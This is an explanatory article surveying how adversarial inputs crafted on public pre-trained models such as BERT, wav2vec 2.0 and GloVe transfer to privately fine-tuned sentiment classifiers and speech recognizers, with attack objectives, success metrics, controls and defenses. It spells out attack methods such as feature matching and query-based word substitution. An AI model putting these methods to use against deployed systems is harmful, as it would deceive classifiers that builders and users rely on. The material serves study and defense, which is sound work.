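# Do adversarial examples made on a pre-trained model fool the sentiment classifiers and speech recognizers built from it?

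## Pre-trained models, adversarial examples and the kinds of transfer

A pre-trained model is a neural network that a company or university trains once on a large body of general text or audio and publishes for others to build on. Many sentiment classifiers (programs that label a text as positive or negative) and speech recognizers are built from such models. Their builders download the public network, usually add a small part for the task, and train some or all of the combined network on their own labelled examples. Outsiders may be able to use the finished system only through an interface, without being able to inspect it, but the pre-trained model it was built from remains public.

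An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Making one is easiest with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), because the attacker can then compute which small change does the most harm. An attacker who lacks the private model's weights can do that computation on the public model instead and hope that the altered input also fools the private one. When it does, the example has transferred. Published success rates range from zero to 100%. Much of that spread comes from how closely the two models are related, and some from what each paper counts as a success.

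### From public model to classifier or recognizer

The standard example for text is BERT, a network from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without human labels. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), blanks out most of them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the originals well from the words on both sides. The network also learns to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Training on unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts of it is usually called self-supervised pre-training. It produces an encoder, a stack of layers that turns text into features, with one list of numbers for each token. A checkpoint is one saved set of an encoder's weights.

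BERT's input always starts with a special classification token. To build a sentiment classifier, the builder takes the encoder's final features for that token, a vector C of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, and adds a weight matrix W with one row for each label. The label probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Layers added on top of an encoder this way are called the head. With two labels, the head has 1,536 weights and the encoder has 110 million, so only about one weight in 70,000 is new. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making without large language models, still describes the same arrangement.

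The speech counterpart is *wav2vec 2.0*, from Facebook AI (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). Its convolutional layers (banks of sliding filters) turn the raw waveform into a vector about every 20 milliseconds. A Transformer, the type of network that BERT also uses, then relates these vectors to one another across the whole utterance. Pre-training hides about half of the time steps, and the network learns to tell the true content of each gap from 100 distractors. To get a recognizer, the builder adds one linear layer with 30 outputs, for the characters and a word boundary, and trains the model with a loss called CTC (connectionist temporal classification). The recognizer labels each short slice of audio and then merges the labels into text.

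Builders differ in how much of the encoder they train along with the head. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights. Baevski and colleagues trained only the new output layer for the first 10,000 updates, then trained the Transformer as well, but never changed the convolutional layers. A wav2vec 2.0 recognizer fine-tuned by their recipe therefore keeps the published weights in its first layers, which are the first to process any altered sound. *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* (2021) reports a BERT classifier in which only the last two of twelve layers changed.

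At the other end of the range, the encoder is frozen, so its weights don't change during training. *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of ten speech tasks that uses frozen encoders. Each task has a small head that takes a weighted sum of the encoder's layer outputs as input. For speech recognition the head is a two-layer recurrent network trained with a CTC loss, and for simpler tasks such as emotion recognition it is a single linear layer. *On the Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for Spoken Language Understanding* (2024) adds a frozen encoder with a much larger head, which has more weights to train than the small head but fewer than fine-tuning.

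Freezing the encoder lowers accuracy somewhat, though less than one might expect. With 100 hours of labelled speech and a simple language model, the smaller wav2vec 2.0 misrecognized 4.8% of words when frozen in the SUPERB benchmark and 3.4% when Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned it. The comparison is rough because the heads also differ. Builders therefore have reason to do either, so a recognizer "built on wav2vec 2.0" may contain the original encoder or one in which most weights have changed.

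Some published models, such as Whisper, are already speech recognizers and need no new head. Whisper is an encoder-decoder model that produces its transcript token by token, each conditioned on the earlier ones. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies organizations that fine-tune such a model for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. Because Whisper as published outputs text, an attacker can directly try to make that text wrong. BERT as published gives no sentiment label and wav2vec 2.0 straight from pre-training outputs no characters, so an attacker must either disturb the features themselves or train a stand-in head first.

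### Altered inputs in audio and in text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, x, and the attacker adds a second list of the same length, δ, the perturbation. The usual limit is a ceiling ε on the size of every number in δ. Let f be the model, y the correct transcript and L the training loss, which is large when the model's output is far from a given text. An untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong output, solves

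maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

A targeted attack seeks one chosen output y*. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, write it as

minimize L(f(x + δ), y*) + c‖δ‖², with every |δᵢ| < ε,

where the second term, weighted by a constant c, keeps the added energy low. Both problems have the same standard solution, projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each number in the recording, moves all of them a small step in the helpful direction, cuts back whatever exceeds ε, and repeats. Olivier and colleagues took 10,000 such steps for their main experiment.

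None of this works directly on text. No word lies 0.1% of the way from "good" to "bad", so the attacker has to swap whole words or characters. *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models*, a survey by Guo, Xie and colleagues (2022), describes a typical method called TextFooler. The method deletes each word in turn to see how much the classifier's score changes, ranks the words by that effect, and replaces the important ones with near-synonyms until the label changes.

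Changes to text are supposed to preserve its meaning, which is much harder to enforce than a limit on loudness. Suppose an attacker changes "a delight" to "a diversion" in a film review, and the classifier then labels the review negative. The attack may have fooled the classifier, or the new label may be correct because the replacement made the review less favorable. A count of flipped labels includes both kinds of case unless somebody checks the altered texts.

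Sentiment classifiers and speech recognizers also differ in how many wrong outputs an attacker can aim for. With two sentiment labels, only one is wrong, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. They are very different for a speech recognizer, because a targeted attack has to produce one specific transcription, and Olivier and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁶ possible five-word English outputs.

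### Three kinds of transfer

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines an adversarial example as transferable when it fools both the model on which the attacker made it and another model. The first is the source model (also called the proxy, surrogate or substitute model), and the second is the target model. The definition applies however the two models are related, but for systems built from public checkpoints, that relationship is the most important thing to know.

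| Kind | Relation of source and target | Example in text | Example in speech | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-checkpoint transfer | Same pre-trained weights at the start | BERT to a sentiment classifier built from that copy of BERT | Whisper to a Polish recognizer fine-tuned from it | The exact encoder before any fine-tuning |
| Cross-checkpoint transfer | Similar design, different pre-trained weights | BERT classifier to RoBERTa classifier | wav2vec 2.0 recognizer to HuBERT recognizer | A relative of the encoder |
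| Cross-architecture transfer | Different design | BERT classifier to a recurrent network | wav2vec 2.0 recognizer to Whisper | Only the task |

RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT, and HuBERT is a speech encoder with nearly the same layers as wav2vec 2.0 but a different pre-training task.

Same-checkpoint transfer comes in two forms. The source can be the public model itself or a sibling, which is a downstream model (a system for one task built on the pre-trained one) that the attacker has trained from the same checkpoint on their own data. Nafez and colleagues consider both. The attacker doesn't see the target's head, training data or final weights in either form.

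Transfer across checkpoints can involve models with much or little in common. The large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that Olivier and colleagues used as sources learned from the same 60,000 hours of audiobooks, so they share data as well as design. Another of their targets learned from a different collection of recordings. The smaller and larger wav2vec 2.0 models also count as different checkpoints, since they have the same design but different depths and separate weights. A success rate "across checkpoints" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the two models shared training data, design or depth.

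The literature uses "transfer" for all three cases, but inconsistently. Nafez and colleagues treat an attack that goes from a public base model to a recognizer fine-tuned from it as the central case of transfer. Olivier and colleagues italicize such pairs in one of their tables, noting that they "do not correspond to a transferred attack", and reserve the word for targets with other pre-trained weights. One paper could therefore report as a striking transfer result an experiment that the other would leave out of its total. Guo and colleagues make a different distinction. Their "landscape" transferability is from one downstream model to another, even between tasks, and is higher when both come from the same pre-trained model. Their "portrait" transferability is from the pre-trained model to the models built from it. Their main example is a hidden backdoor planted by a malicious publisher,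 which is a different threat from an altered input.

Papers also label the attacker's knowledge inconsistently. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, distinguishes four levels. A white-box attacker knows every component of the target, a grey-box attacker knows some of them, a black-box attacker knows only the task and the kind of training data, and a no-box attacker doesn't know even that. On this scale, an attacker who has the checkpoint the target was built from is probably grey-box. Nafez and colleagues call the same situation black-box because the finished system's weights are private. Both usages are defensible, but a reader who assumes that a black-box attacker knew almost nothing will overrate the attack.

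Being able to query the target is separate from knowing its parts. An attacker who can query the target can try many candidate perturbations and keep the one that works. Nafez and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which the attacker cannot query the target while making the perturbation.

### How papers measure success

For classifiers, the common measure is the fooling rate. Gu and colleagues define it as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the source model and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. If an attacker alters 1,000 reviews, and 600 fool the source and 300 of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%, although only 30% of the attempts succeeded. Their formula for untargeted attacks also counts an input as a success even if the target misclassifies the unaltered version. The smaller BERT classifies 93.5% of the sentences in a standard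 sentiment test correctly, so the other 6.5% would count as "fooled" without any attack. Careful experiments exclude inputs that the target already misclassifies.

For recognizers the basic measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Because of the insertions it can exceed 1. If the reference has four words and the recognizer writes ten unrelated ones, that makes four substitutions and six insertions, for a WER of 2.5. An average WER under attack can therefore owe a lot to a few runaway transcripts.

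Olivier and colleagues derive two success rates from it. Write WER(a, b) for the error rate of transcript a against reference b. Then

targeted rate = max(1 − WER(output, attacker's text), 0)

untargeted rate = min(WER(output, true text), 1).

If the attacker wants an eight-word sentence and the target model writes it with two wrong words, the WER against the attacker's text is 2/8 = 0.25 and the targeted rate is 75%. Abdullah and colleagues count a transfer as successful only if the target writes the attacker's exact text, so this output would score zero under their rule. An average targeted rate of 75% also doesn't show how many attacks were useful. It could come from transcripts that are all three-quarters right, or from three perfect transcripts for every complete failure.

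The untargeted rate is above zero even without an attack, because recognizers make mistakes on clean speech. One of the models that Olivier and colleagues tested has a WER of 21.7% on ordinary recordings, so its untargeted rate is about that high before any attack. Nafez and colleagues avoid this by checking whether the WER under attack is far above the WER on the clean version. Targeted rates computed on characters instead of words also start above zero, because two unrelated English sentences match on some letters by chance. Olivier and colleagues put the character error rate between random sentences at 80 to 85%, which would give a targeted rate of 15 to 20% without any attack.

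The size of an audio perturbation is usually given as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²),

where ‖x‖² is the energy of the speech (the sum of its squared values) and ‖δ‖² that of the added noise. At 30 dB the ratio of energies is 10³, so the noise has one thousandth of the energy of the speech. Higher numbers mean quieter noise. The scale is easy to misread, because small differences on it are large in energy: the limit of 27 dB in Nafez and colleagues' experiments permits about twice the noise energy of the 30 dB that Olivier and colleagues report. The ratio also leaves out how the noise sounds, since human hearing is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. Text has no equivalent unit. Papers there limit the share of replaced words or require a minimum score for similarity of meaning, and their limits are hard to compare.

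### Why a transfer rate needs controls

Suppose that a perturbation made on a public model raises the word error rate of a private recognizer from 5% to 40%. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with the public model, because plain noise also causes recognition errors. A control can measure this by adding random noise with the same SNR to the same recordings. If random noise raises the error rate to only 7%, the perturbation's design caused nearly all of the increase. If the rate reaches 35%, the private recognizer is fragile to noise in general, and the public model had little to do with the result. In text, the matching control replaces the same number of randomly chosen words with synonyms. The control matters most for untargeted attacks, since random noise will almost never produce a sentence of the attacker's choosing.

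A second control tests what causes the transfer. Two models built from one checkpoint share their starting weights, design and pre-training data, any of which might cause it. To separate these causes, an experimenter trains two copies of a model on the same data with the same settings and changes only the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. Transfer between these copies shows how much shared data and design contribute without shared weights. Abdullah and colleagues ran this test on DeepSpeech, an older recurrent recognizer trained from scratch. They used only recordings that every copy had transcribed correctly, and none of 17,243 targeted examples transferred. Using the same seed didn't produce transfer either, because parallel computation on graphics processors is not exactly repeatable and the copies still differed. Olivier and Raj (2022), in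 *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, observe that researchers rarely claim that attacks on recognizers transfer.

With pre-trained models, random seeds affect both pre-training and fine-tuning. When Devlin and colleagues restarted an unstable fine-tuning run, they reshuffled the data and initialized a new classifier layer but kept the same checkpoint. Comparing two classifiers made this way tests same-checkpoint transfer, but doesn't show what would happen without the shared weights. Testing that requires a second pre-training run from another seed. One such run for the larger wav2vec 2.0 model on its full audiobook collection took 5.2 days on 128 GPUs, which is presumably more computing than most studies of attacks have available. The usual substitute is a public checkpoint from another laboratory, which tends to differ in its pre-training task or data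 as well as its seed.

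## How a perturbation passes from a shared encoder to a downstream model

The head of a downstream classifier receives only the encoder's features. If the encoder is frozen, an attacker who has the public checkpoint can compute exactly how a perturbation will change those features inside the private system. But the attacker can't see the head, so they have to choose a perturbation without knowing which feature changes would alter the head's answer.

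### The condition for a changed answer

Take a classifier with two labels, y = +1 for positive and y = −1 for negative. Its linear head multiplies the features f(x) by weights w and adds a constant b, and the sign of the score w·f(x) + b decides the label. (In a two-label BERT classifier, w is the difference between the two rows of the head's weight matrix.) The margin

m = y(w·f(x) + b)

is positive when the answer is correct. A perturbation δ shifts the features by

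D = f(x + δ) − f(x),

which changes the margin to m + y(w·D). The answer flips only if the new margin is negative, which means

−y(w·D) > m.

The size of w·D is at most |w| times |D|, where the bars stand for length. A flip therefore needs |D| > m/|w|, where m/|w| is the distance from the features to the head's decision boundary. A shift longer than that distance can still fail to cause a flip if it points the wrong way.

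Suppose f(x) = (2, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0, and the correct label is positive. The score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the features lie about 0.71 from the boundary. A perturbation that causes the shift D = (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, lowers the score to −0.4 and flips the label. Now suppose another classifier uses the same encoder but has a head with w = (0, 1) and b = 0. Its score for the original input is also 1, but the same shift raises it to 1.6, so the attack increases this classifier's confidence in the correct label.

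Fine-tuning can also make the attack on the first classifier fail. If it halves the shift to (−0.4, 0.3) and changes nothing else, the score falls only to 0.3 and the label stays positive. The shift is now 0.5 long, shorter than the 0.71 needed to change the label, so it would fail in any direction. Real fine-tuning also changes the shift's direction, the head's weights and the margin, so it can help or hurt the attacker.

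Guessing a direction that will fool a head is much harder in a real encoder than in an example with two features. The smaller BERT has 768 features, and a shift in a random direction typically has only about 1/28 of its length (one over the square root of 768) along any given head's weight vector w, so it would have to be about 28 times as long as the shortest shift that flips the answer. Attackers can succeed with much shorter shifts than that, presumably because a trained head relies on the features that differ between real inputs, and a shift that imitates such a difference will cross the boundaries of many heads.

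With more than two labels, the same condition applies to each wrong label, and w is the difference between that label's weights and the correct label's. In a CTC recognizer, the condition applies to every short slice of audio. An attacker who wants a specific sentence must meet it at many slices at once, while one who only wants to damage the transcript may need to meet it at only a few.

### Three objectives that need only the encoder

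The simplest objective is to maximize |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, the distance the features move, within the limit on δ. This makes the shift large but leaves its direction partly to chance. *Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) used the public model's original head to choose the direction. That model sorted photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labeled collection. The attack found other ImageNet categories to which the model assigned a high probability for a picture, then pushed the picture's features towards one of them. The target system used a frozen ImageNet encoder with a new last layer for ten different categories. Its error rate rose from 22.10% to 66.19%.

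Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase didn't depend on the attack's design. The set-up is also unclear, because the paper describes the target as a ResNet50 and then the attacker's encoder as "the same" ResNet18. One name is presumably a mistake, but if it isn't, the two models didn't share weights.

Another objective is to pull the features towards those of a second input. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) minimized |f(x + δ) − f(t)|, where t is, for example, a picture of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. If the match were exact, every head would give the altered picture the same output as t. In practice the features differ by some remainder r. By the inequality above, a linear head that labels t with margin m(t) gives the altered picture the same label whenever |r| < m(t)/|w|. The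 attacker needs an example of the desired class but no knowledge of the head.

This worked in 92.6% of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of pictures on a face recognizer with 65 people and a frozen encoder. Wang and colleagues also made ordinary adversarial examples against the public model's labels and sent those to the private systems, but fewer than 0.3% caused an error. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the different last layers, but Abdelkader and colleagues also used the public model's labels and did much better. The attack method probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues used one that looks for the smallest alteration that fools the public model, which is likely to leave the features only just past that model's boundary. Abdelkader and colleagues kept optimizing the alteration for up to 80 steps within a fixed limit.

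The same technique can reveal which checkpoint a private system came from. Wang and colleagues made inputs whose features were as close to zero as possible in one candidate encoder. If the private system uses that encoder, w·f(x) is close to zero and the output is close to the constants b, which are nearly equal across classes. They tested seven systems, each built on a different public encoder, and measured how uneven the outputs were on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for the wrong ones. The method even distinguished two releases of one Google model that differ only in their weights. It failed when the builder had retrained more than the last layer.

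The remaining objective is to drive a single feature to a very high value and keep all the others at zero. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, introduced it for attackers who have no example of any class the private system recognizes. With feature i at a value a and the rest at zero, the scores of two classes differ by a times the difference between their weights for that feature. Softmax turns this difference into a confidence exponentially. If the weights differ by only 0.01 and a is 1,000, the scores differ by 10 and the favored class gets a probability of 99.995%. At a = 50 it would get 62%. The attacker doesn't know which class a given feature favors, but can make one input for each feature and try them in turn. Formally, each input x minimizes

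γ(fᵢ(x) − 1000)² + β Σ max(fₗ(x), 0)²,

where the sum runs over all features l other than i, and γ and β are constants that balance the two terms. Negative values cost nothing because the network's next step sets them to zero anyway.

### One very large feature: spoken commands and faces

Rezaei and Liu's spoken-command experiment is an early test of an encoder-only attack on audio. They trained a small convolutional network to recognize the ten spoken digits, then retrained its last layers on a set of short commands such as "stop" and "left". The attack used only the digit network. They counted an input as successful if the command recognizer assigned it to any class with at least 99% confidence. Of the crafted inputs, 98.21% succeeded against a recognizer with five classes, 93.75% with ten and 84.17% with fifteen. Triggering every class at least once took 37, 114 and 812 attempts, respectively.

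The amount of retraining data hardly affected the attack's success. Rezaei and Liu retrained the digit network on six commands it had never learned, varying the number of recordings per command from 50 to 2,000. The recognizer's accuracy on ordinary speech rose from 77.56% to 92.04%, while the attack's success rate stayed between 95.00% and 97.81%. One would expect this if the weakness lies in the frozen features and in softmax, since more data only improves the head.

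A classifier always picks some class, so these high numbers measure misplaced confidence, not how often altered speech fools a recognizer. That is a concern for a voice login, the use Rezaei and Liu had in mind. Their attack started from a blank input, not a recording of a person, and built a table of spectral features (numbers that summarize which frequencies are present at each moment). They didn't turn the tables back into sound, so it isn't known whether a microphone could deliver them. The recognizer chose among at most fifteen labels and wrote no text. The network was also tiny by later standards, and the builders' part was limited to its last layers. Rezaei and Liu give no figure for how often random inputs would have passed in the speech test, but in their face test, 12.60% of random photographs of strangers did.

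In their face experiments, Rezaei and Liu tested what weakens the attack, using VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network with 4,096 features. With five people to recognize and only the last layer retrained, 87.82% of the crafted images succeeded. Retraining more layers lowered this rate because the private encoder then differed from the public one. Rezaei and Liu show the drop only in a plot and judge it too small to serve as a defense. Retraining more layers also reduced accuracy on ordinary faces, since the builder had few pictures to retrain with. Adding new layers on top of the encoder barely lowered the success rate. With three new layers instead of one, 85.67% of the images still succeeded, though it took about five times as many attempts to make the model identify all five people.

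Adding a reject class, an extra label that means "none of these" and is trained on pictures of other people, reduced the attack's success rate more. Depending on how many such pictures the builder included, the rate fell to as low as 41.40%, but at that setting accuracy had fallen to 87.72%.

The most effective measure was also the simplest, a cap on feature values. In ordinary face pictures the largest feature averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.22, while the attack aimed for 1,000. A system that refuses any input with a feature above 50 would therefore catch it. Rezaei and Liu report that the attack's success rate fell to 0.27% when they limited it to feature values of 200, and to 0.0007% with a limit of 50. With one input per feature, a single success would give 0.024%, so the 0.0007% must be an average over many models or a fraction printed as a percentage. If both figures are fractions,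 the attack would still succeed 27% of the time with a limit of 200, but a limit of 50 would stop nearly every attempt under either reading. The cap works because this attack needs abnormal features. It would do little against the method of Wang and colleagues, which imitates the features of a real picture.

### What fine-tuning does to the attack

Most of the results so far concern frozen encoders, for which the attacker knows the shift exactly. Wang and colleagues also attacked systems whose builders had retrained more. They chose for each task whichever amount of retraining gave the best accuracy, and got these results:

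| Task | Encoder layers left unchanged | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The trend is steep, but retraining may not account for all of it, because the tasks, the limits on the perturbation and, in one case, the network also changed. The untargeted result for irises is less impressive than it looks, because the success rate stayed near 100% even when the attack imitated the wrong layer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the iris system's sensitivity to noise of any kind.

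For a cleaner comparison, Wang and colleagues twice built a classifier of ants and bees from a tutorial for PyTorch, a software library. The targeted attack succeeded in 88.0% of cases when the encoder was frozen and in 87.4% when all layers were fine-tuned. They attribute the similar results to the short training at a low learning rate, which barely changed the weights. Knowing that a model was fine-tuned is therefore not enough to predict whether an attack will work. The attack almost always failed on the flower classifier and usually succeeded on the ants-and-bees classifier, although both were fully fine-tuned.

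Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, come closest to isolating the effect of shared weights. They made adversarial examples on a network trained on one set of handwritten digits (MNIST) and tested them on networks of the same design trained to read another set (USPS). At the largest perturbation, a target trained from scratch still classified more than 80% of the examples correctly. Accuracy was 70.59% when source and target had both been fine-tuned from a third network trained on house numbers, and 17.53% when the target had been fine-tuned from the source itself. All three targets had the same design and task, so the large differences must come from their initial weights.

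But the conditions favored the attacker. The target had only 74 labeled images to learn from, so training was unlikely to move its weights far from the source's. Source and target also had the same ten labels, so an attack aimed at the source's labels also suited the target. In another combination of digit sets, starting from a common network didn't make attacks transfer more easily by the paper's measure.

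Fine-tuning made networks more resistant to direct attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a fine-tuned network classified 84.96% of directly attacked images correctly, compared with 50.86% for a network trained from scratch. A builder who tests only this kind of attack could conclude that fine-tuning had made the system safer, and miss its weakness to examples made on the public model. On the MNIST-to-USPS task, examples made on the source model lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did, partly because the direct attack took only a single step and was therefore weak.

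Adversarial examples can transfer between models that don't share weights. Abdelkader and colleagues also attacked image classifiers that had the same design and training data as the source but were trained from different random seeds. At the largest perturbation, accuracy fell to about 11%. Nothing transferred between the copies of the speech recognizer DeepSpeech, but those attacks had to produce an exact sentence, while the image attacks only had to cause a wrong label. For untargeted attacks on images, shared training data can apparently produce much of the transfer that shared weights do.

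In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) found that fine-tuning changed the weights of the early layers least in the three networks they measured. They therefore designed a perturbation that makes the first layer's output as large as possible, reasoning that a disturbance there would survive fine-tuning. They used a single perturbation for all images, limited to 5% of the brightness range. Across ten tasks, fine-tuned versions of a ResNet101 misclassified 72.20% of the altered images on average. An attack on the output of a head attached to the public encoder reached 43.86%, and a stronger version reached 59.34%. Against a vision Transformer, the first-layer attack averaged 95.30%.

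These error rates include mistakes the models would make without an attack, and they vary widely between tasks. On the ResNet101, the error rate under the same attack was 94.24% in a task with car models and 11.40% in one with house numbers, where the attack may have had almost no effect. Still, the comparison between attacks supports the point about early layers. The unchanged convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0 are an obvious parallel.

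The success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack on faces fell to 1.2% when it matched one face's features to another's at layer 10 or earlier. This only appears to contradict Ban and Dong's result, because the two attacks had different aims. Early layers detect lines and edges, and making one face's edges match another's requires a visible change. Ban and Dong only had to disturb those layers, which requires a much smaller change.

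### Attacks and defenses in 2026

Two 2026 papers by an overlapping group at Sichuan University show recent progress in both attacks and defences, though both deal only with images. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same objective as Wang and colleagues, pulling an image's features towards those of a chosen picture. They train a second network to produce a perturbation for each image, which avoids solving a new optimization problem every time. The attacker needs the public encoder, some images of any kind and one picture of the desired class.

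The attack was tested on ten encoders that had the same design and pre-training images but different self-supervised methods. When the encoders were frozen, an average of 61% to 100% of the altered images received the chosen picture's label, depending on which images the attacker and the builder had used. The attack also worked on CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and captions, with average success rates from 89% to almost 100%.

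When builders fine-tuned the encoder along with the head, the averages for single encoders ranged from 84.26% to 100%. Lei and colleagues say that the encoder's weights changed very little during fine-tuning, but they give no measurement of the change. The result therefore agrees with the ants-and-bees case, in which light fine-tuning offered no protection. It doesn't show what happens after heavy fine-tuning, so it may not contradict the flower result of 2018, although it appears to. The fine-tuning results also cover only six of the ten encoders, and leave out the four on which the attack had done worst with frozen weights.

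The paper also reports a test of perturbations made on a different encoder from the one the victim uses. On average, perturbations from one encoder succeeded against the other eight in the test 56% to 81% of the time, depending on the source encoder. Rates for single pairs ranged from 3.61% to 99.87%. All of these encoders had learned from the same small photographs, which probably makes transfer easier than it would be between checkpoints from different laboratories. The test did not measure how much different speech checkpoints have in common, or how well encoder attacks work on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

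Earlier proposed defenses mostly tried to make the private system differ from the public encoder. Wang and colleagues retrained the face recognizer to keep its features a set distance from the public encoder's. This reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.87%, but untargeted attacks still succeeded 91.45% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. Randomly deleting input pixels gave a similar result but lowered accuracy more. They also suggested combining several systems built on different public encoders, so that a perturbation made for one would have to fool the others too, but they didn't measure how well this works.

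*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) developed that idea into a defense called ZePAD, which runs three encoders side by side. The builder trains two public encoders further on altered images with their correct labels, and trains the third on clean images from the task at hand. Each encoder has its own head, and the system gives more weight to whichever is most confident. The third encoder should be most confident on clean images, and the other two on altered ones.

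ZePAD worked well but unevenly against AdvEncoder, an untargeted attack on encoders. On house numbers, it raised average accuracy on attacked images from 13.11% to 86.97% and accuracy on clean images from 66.41% to 94.59%. The gain on clean images is large because the undefended system relied on an encoder pre-trained on unrelated photographs, while ZePAD adds one trained on house numbers. On STL10, a set of ordinary photographs, the defense raised accuracy under attack from 52.03% to 73.13% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The "zero sacrifice" in the paper's title holds on average, but clean accuracy dropped by almost four percentage points for one encoder.

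Diversity among the encoders accounts for a good part of the protection. In a test with one encoder and one set of animal pictures, combining three encoders raised accuracy under attack from 35.46% to 59.40%, without any training on altered images. Adding that training raised it to 74.71%.

No one has published a test of the targeted attack against the ZePAD defense. The attack paper includes no tests against defenses, and ZePAD's threat model covers only untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues warned that an attacker who knows which models are combined can optimize against all of them at once, and they cite earlier work in which this succeeded with full access to the models. An attacker with only the public checkpoints would find this harder, because two of ZePAD's encoders have changed since publication and the third was never public.

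## Text: attacks that use the pre-trained model a classifier was built from

An attacker on text has to replace whole words, so they can't steer the features as finely as in the attacks on images. An attacker who can't see the head therefore needs another way to learn which words will change its output. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) assume an attacker who has the public model, can submit a limited number of texts to the private classifier and sees the probability of each label.

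Most of the experiments use GloVe, a published table with 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words. A word has the same numbers in every sentence, so GloVe is much simpler than an encoder such as BERT. The classifier's builder copies these numbers, called word vectors, into its first layer, then trains a recurrent network and a linear output layer on top. The vectors can stay frozen or change during training.

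### The word-score attack

The attacker first submits single words as if each were a whole review. If the classifier gives "dull" a 90% probability of being negative and a 10% probability of being positive, the word scores 0.8 for negative and 0 for positive. In general, a word w that favors class A over class B gets the score

K(w) = p_A − p_B

for A and zero for B. To predict the label of a whole text, the attacker adds up its words' scores for each class, divides each total by the share of the vocabulary that favors that class, and picks the larger result.

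This ignores word order but works well. On 4,000 news articles, half of them fake, Pal and Tople got the correct label 97.4% of the time with scores from a classifier with fine-tuned vectors, and 85.82% with scores from one with frozen vectors. The test set had only 1,000 articles, so most of the 4,000 must have come from the training data, which probably inflates both figures.

Scoring the whole vocabulary of the fake-news classifier would take 43,348 queries. The attacker instead queries the most common words and trains a shadow model on the answers. The shadow model's first layer contains the public GloVe vectors, so it can learn that words with vectors close to that of "dull" tend to favor the same class. It then predicts scores for the words the attacker never submitted. Its accuracy on those words depended on the number of queries and on what the builder had done with the vectors:

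| Private fake-news classifier | 10 queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen GloVe vectors | 67.1% | 78.2% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| Fine-tuned GloVe vectors | 59.9% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| Random starting weights | 51.9% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 56.6% |

The random row starts close to 50%, so the percentages presumably show how often the shadow model picked the class that a word favors. The public vectors are clearly informative when the private classifier uses them unchanged. After fine-tuning, the shadow model built with 1,000 queries was only about 12 percentage points better than chance.

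To alter a text, the attack program starts with the words that contribute most to its current label. For each word, it looks up the nearest neighbors in GloVe and discards any that are a different part of speech. It then replaces the word with the remaining neighbor that scores highest for the desired label. It continues until it reaches a limit on the share of replaced words or runs out of candidates. This stage needs no more queries, so the same 1,000 queries can be used to alter any number of texts.

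Pal and Tople tested the attack on IMDB film reviews, using a classifier with fine-tuned vectors. The attack could replace up to 20% of the words in each review. With 20 candidate neighbors per word, the classifier labeled 94.2% of positive reviews negative and 95.9% of negative reviews positive. They also trained a version with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The rates against that version were slightly higher, at 95.9% and 97.5%, so dropout gave no protection. They drew the reviews at random, so these figures may include some of the 10% or so that the classifier mislabels without an attack.

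With ten neighbors instead of 20, the rates fell to between 82.8% and 89.6%. The attack therefore works better when it can use words that are less similar to the originals, and some of its replacements are strange. In one of the paper's examples, "terrible acting, terrible plot" becomes "unspeakable directing, unspeakable assassination". In another, a film's laughs go from "few and far between" to "several and far between". GloVe puts words close together when they occur in similar contexts, even if their meanings differ.

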